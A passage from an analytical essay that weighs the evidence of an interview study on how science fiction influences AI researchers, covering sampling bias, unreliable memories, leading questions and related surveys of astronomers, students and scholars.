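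Eveleth doubts that better reading would change these people, since they already cite books that cast people like them as the villains. Jemisin suspects they mention SF because it makes them seem smart. But some warnings in fiction seem to work. David Brin, another of the novelists in *Nautilus*, says that retired military officers credit films such as *Dr. Strangelove* and *WarGames* with changes that helped prevent an accidental war. Preventing such a war was part of those officers' job, so they had good reason to take the films as warnings.

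Musk's and Amodei's comments aren't evidence of what the twenty interviewees thought. Leaders choose which novels to mention in public, where a favourite book is part of their image, and they have far more power than the interviewees to act on a misreading. Dillon doesn't report that any interviewee treated the Culture as a plan.

### A narrow stock of stories

If researchers use a few well-known stories to think about the future, they may overlook futures that nobody has written about. Grba worries that science fiction makes certain ideas canonical, whether or not they are sound, at the expense of alternatives.

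The clearest evidence comes from people outside the field. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none in science or engineering, in two rounds, one before ChatGPT arrived and one after. They asked each student to imagine a bad future with AI and a good one, however unlikely, and separately asked what the student expected. The students described bad futures easily and in detail, and about a third used a film such as *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* as shorthand. Their descriptions of good futures were short and vague. One student said that healthcare and education "would be much better". Only 15 of the 60 liked SF, so its plots reach people who don't seek them out. The students thought that milder versions of the films' problems could happen, though they didn't treat the films as forecasts.

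Scholars who study AI see similar gaps. Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 of them for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*. The interviewees felt that the dominant stories show AI either as a threat or as the answer to everything. The subjects they found missing included cooking, gardening and cleaning. Bujold's point about drama explains this fairly well, since a machine that does household chores is an unlikely subject for a blockbuster.

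AI researchers may lack variety in their pictures of a good future, which is a different shortage from the students'. All three of Dillon's examples describe much that a reader might want to live in, so the researchers who named them had detailed pictures of such a future. But Jin, Vincent and Hamarneh (2025) argue in *AI for Just Work* that the AI community's vision is largely a "monoculture" built around replacing human workers and raising productivity. They are writing about the field's aims and not its novels, but the Culture fits that vision well, because its machines have taken over all the necessary work. The Mars trilogy is a better source of alternatives, because Robinson's settlers have more work than they can do and argue about who should control it.

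Reading more widely would help, though few stories explain how a society gets from the present to a future people want. Vicsek and Pinter suggest backcasting, in which a group describes a future it wants and then works backwards to the steps that could lead there. A group that started from the Culture would have to explain how the Minds came to be benevolent.

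## Can twenty interviews show that fiction influences AI research?

A researcher who says that Asimov's stories led them into cognitive robotics is making three claims that are easily confused: that they read the stories, that they believe the stories affected them, and that the stories changed what they did. The interviews are good evidence of the reading, because few people would lie about having read Asimov as children, although someone talking to a literary scholar may be quicker to mention *Madame Bovary* than a recent thriller. Interviews are also about the best evidence there is of what people believe about their own influences. They are much weaker evidence that a story changed anything, because to know that we would have to compare the researcher's life with one in which they never read Asimov, which neither the researcher nor the interviewer can observe.

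The missing comparison matters much more for career choice and ethical thinking than for science communication, where researchers know which films they use. Dillon doesn't draw this distinction in her 2022 summary, where she states flatly that scientists' reading "also influences their scientific thought and practice".

### Volunteers and their memories

The mailing list was probably biased, and researchers who never read novels were probably also less likely to volunteer to talk about them.

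A survey of astronomers shows how much this kind of selection can matter. *Evidencing the interaction between science fiction enthusiasm and career aspirations* (Stanway, 2022) describes a poster at the UK's National Astronomy Meeting that invited people to place a sticker on a chart to show how they felt about SF, from loathing to loving it, and how much it had influenced their career or life choices. Of the 239 stickers, 223 (93%) were on the side of liking SF and 164 (69%) were on the side of influence. But 643 people attended in person, so about 400 left no sticker. The share of in-person attendees influenced by SF would be about 26% if it had influenced none of those 400, and about 88% if it had influenced all of them.

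Stanway thinks most of the missing astronomers never noticed the poster, which was one of roughly 180 at a crowded conference during a pandemic. That is plausible, but the poster was about astronomical disasters in science fiction, so fans of the genre were surely the most likely to read it.

The interviews also relied on people's memories of what they had read since childhood. A roboticist can easily remember childhood books about robots and forget those about horses. People may also forget whether they became interested in science or SF first. In 2021 Stanway polled 36 members of her own research group at Warwick, and a number of them commented that they had liked science before they liked SF. One said that SF appealed to the sense of wonder they had got from books about the planets at the age of five. Several others felt that real events and factual programmes, such as the Moon landings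 or Carl Sagan's documentary series *Cosmos*, had affected them more than fiction, and interviews mainly about novels could miss such influences.

### Questions that invite a story of influence

Interviewees could answer "none" when asked about influence, but someone who has just described their favourite books at length may find it awkward to say that the books made no difference. Chubb and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their interviews with scholars of AI. Their interviewees all treated the dominant stories about AI as well known and polarised, partly because of how the interview was set up.

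Different questions about fiction's influence can produce opposite answers. Stanway cites Lindy Orthia's 2019 survey of 575 people interested in both science and *Doctor Who*. Between 75% and 78% of those who answered said the series had had no effect on their choice of career or education, whereas most of the astronomers reported some influence from SF. Orthia asked about one television series, while the astronomers could consider everything they had read or watched. The two groups were also very different, since only 35% of Orthia's respondents worked in science, and neither result is a safe guide to AI researchers.

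Scientists may also talk about SF in a habitual way. *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026), a Hungarian review of research on SF, AI and robots, describes Jenny Kitzinger's interviews with scientists and policymakers. Kitzinger noticed that they applied a double standard, treating dystopian SF as a bad influence on the public and utopian SF as a welcome inspiration for experts. A researcher who credits Asimov with inspiring their career and blames *The Terminator* for public fears could be right on both points, or could be repeating what scientists usually say.

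Other pressures could lead people to underreport fiction's influence. In a survey of 194 employees that Pintér also covers, many did not see SF as a legitimate source of ideas at work. People who feel that way might not mention a novel that had helped them.

Some people may be influenced by fiction without noticing. Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 students in Budapest, and only 8 said that SF had not influenced them. Seven of those 8 had brought up SF without prompting. This doesn't prove the seven wrong, since a person can mention *The Matrix* without being influenced by it, but unprompted mentions do provide a check on what people say about themselves. That check is hard to apply to the AI researchers, because they were asked about their reading and nearly every book they mentioned was a response to the question.

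### A taste for both

Even if the interviewees remembered everything perfectly, it would be hard to tell whether fiction had influenced them, because the same curiosity may lead a child both to take radios apart and to enjoy stories about robots. Stanway thinks something like this is likely in astronomy, which she believes appeals to the same people as SF because both try to extend our understanding of the universe. If so, a liking for SF and a career in science would go together even if no story had ever changed anyone's plans.

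The interviews can't separate the two explanations because all twenty people went into AI, which leaves no comparison group. Many children who loved *I, Robot* must have gone into other careers, such as dentistry. If dentists who liked mathematics and machines at school had read just as much Asimov as roboticists had, his stories would seem a poor explanation of why the roboticists chose their field.

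A still better study would record what children read before they choose a subject and then follow them for years. Pintér found few experiments on how SF changes attitudes and no long-term studies. In one experiment Pintér reviewed, 128 engineering students watched SF films, read an article about people and robots, and then answered questions about the future of machines. The experimenters didn't report what the students had thought beforehand, so nobody can tell what the films changed.

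A shared taste can't explain everything, though. Six of the astronomers at the conference disliked SF but said it had strongly influenced them. Stanway suggests that bad science in fiction may have frustrated them into studying real science, or that they enjoyed SF until they learned more physics. A study of what researchers read for pleasure could easily miss people like them.

### What a sample of twenty can show

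Suppose the twenty interviewees had been a random sample of AI researchers in the UK, and ten had reported a particular effect. This is a hypothetical result, not one from Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard's study. The 95% confidence interval for the share of all UK AI researchers who had experienced that effect would run from about 27% to 73%. If the true share were 27%, a sample of twenty would include ten or more such researchers only about 2.5% of the time. If it were 73%, ten or fewer would be equally rare.

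Even if none of the twenty interviewees had reported an effect, as many as one researcher in seven might have experienced it. If a share *p* of researchers have experienced an effect, the chance that twenty people picked at random all lack that experience is (1 − *p*)²⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 14%, the one-sided 95% upper bound. Several of Dillon's examples each come from a single person, and one case in twenty is compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%.

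The real uncertainty is larger because the interviewees were not a random sample. Interviewing two hundred people from the same mailing list would narrow these ranges but not remove the sampling bias.

The finding that a role exists is much safer, because it needs only one sound case. If one researcher uses a film to explain her work, the role exists even if the other nineteen never do this. Twenty interviews are also quite likely to reveal any common role. If one researcher in ten had used fiction in a particular way, a random sample of twenty would include at least one of them about 88% of the time. If only one in twenty had, the chance would be about 64%, so the six roles may leave out some rarer ones. When a role involves cause and effect, as career choice does, even a single case is only as reliable as the interviewee's account of it.

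*What AI researchers read* presents the study as a pilot and says its six roles for literature need testing. However, its abstract describes the roles as "evidencing literature's significance" in AI laboratories and professional cultures. The interviews support this claim if "significance" means that literature plays some part there, but they can't show that the part is large.

### Papers, archives and other interviews

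One way to avoid relying on scientists' memories is to look for traces they leave in their work. *Investigating the Intersection of Science Fiction, Human-Computer Interaction and Computer Science Research* (2018) describes a project to track references to science fiction in computer science papers since the field began. The next planned step was to interview researchers about why they refer to science fiction and what reservations they have about doing so. This was sensible, because a fictional robot's name in an introduction could reflect real influence or just be a joke.

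Scientists also take names from fiction. Stanway's examples from astronomy include the supernova-modelling program TARDIS, named after the time machine in *Doctor Who*, and the distant-galaxy survey BoRG, named after the aliens in *Star Trek*. Like the rooms named after Asimov and Banks, these names are good evidence of a shared culture, but they don't show that the science would have been different without the stories.

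An archive can show what one person read and when. Wiscomb's (2021) doctoral dissertation, *A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI*, studies Herbert Simon, a founder of AI who helped create the Logic Theorist, an early program that proved theorems in logic. Wiscomb assembled about 37,000 documents from Simon's papers and used text mining and close reading to compare Simon's writing with about 450 books from his library.

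Simon loved and translated Greek and Roman tragedies. Wiscomb interprets Simon's first book, *Administrative Behavior*, in light of these plays, and argues that Simon then used the book's picture of the individual in the Logic Theorist. Simon also sought out the Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges to discuss free will. Wiscomb concludes that literature made Simon more open to different methods and "profoundly shaped" his scientific achievements.

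The documents don't depend on what Simon remembered in old age, which is an advantage over interviews. But the link between tragedy and a theorem-proving program is still an interpretation, and nobody knows what Simon would have built without the tragedies. Openness to other fields' methods also doesn't fit neatly into the six roles, so his case may point to another role that didn't come up in the interviews. However, the method only works for people who leave a large archive, which most early-career researchers don't.

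Dillon has taken a similar approach to Alan Turing. Her book in preparation, *Turing's Literature*, focuses on his life from May 1949, when early computers were running in Manchester and Cambridge, to his death in June 1954. According to her staff profile, she relates his work to the intelligent machines imagined by the novelist Samuel Butler and the dramatist George Bernard Shaw, and to fiction about homosexuality by Fred Clayton and Angus Wilson. She also studies Turing's own writing, including "Pryce's Buoy", a short story based on his life. She published an article about the story in July 2026.

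One aim of the book is to show "how one can rigorously study influence". Butler is a promising case because Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence lists his novel *Erewhon* among its references. Other links may rest more on resemblance, which a good critic can find almost anywhere. Dillon seems well aware of this, since in a second book, partly a memoir, she plays with parallels between Turing's life and her own that she has "found (or perhaps invented)".

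The other recent interview studies asked different people different questions. For their study of missing AI stories, Chubb and colleagues mapped the relevant institutes and universities, then approached scholars who had published on AI. This is more systematic than recruiting through a single mailing list, though several people never replied. One of the 25 interviewees said the world was going through "a little bit of a 'story crisis'", meaning there were too few new and nuanced stories. The phrase went into the paper's title, although Chubb and colleagues admit that "crisis" may not be the right word for something so long-standing.

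The interviewees in that study mostly talked about how stories affect the public and hardly mentioned their own reading. Chubb and colleagues note that they collected experts' beliefs about the dominant stories and did not analyse the stories themselves. Their results help to explain why AI researchers so often have to correct ideas from *The Terminator*, but they can't confirm that fiction affects research.

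Vicsek and Pinter come closer to observing fiction's influence, because they could compare the students' vivid bad futures with their vague good ones, a difference they call the "imagination gap". They also found that SF was often the students' main resource for picturing AI in 2021 and 2022, but that in 2024 and 2025, after ChatGPT's release, students relied more on their own experience of using it. If direct experience displaces fiction, people who build AI systems may depend on SF less than the students did, but this is only a guess, because none of the students had a technical background.

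### Reception

The study has had little visible follow-up. In August 2022 McCarty told an online discussion group that Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard had "rigorously pursued" their question, but he edits the journal that published it. Ghazu's essay on self-driving cars in fiction describes the interviews without testing their results. Neither of the two 2026 papers from Budapest cites the study, even though Pintér's has a section on science fiction and experts.

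A brief search of the web and preprints found no study that tests the six roles or sorts new interviews into them, though it may have missed one. The closest thing to a test of any single role is Stanway's survey, which came out in the same month as Dillon's summary and doesn't cite Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard's study. The survey covers career choice in astronomy rather than AI, and relies on the astronomers' own view of what influenced them.
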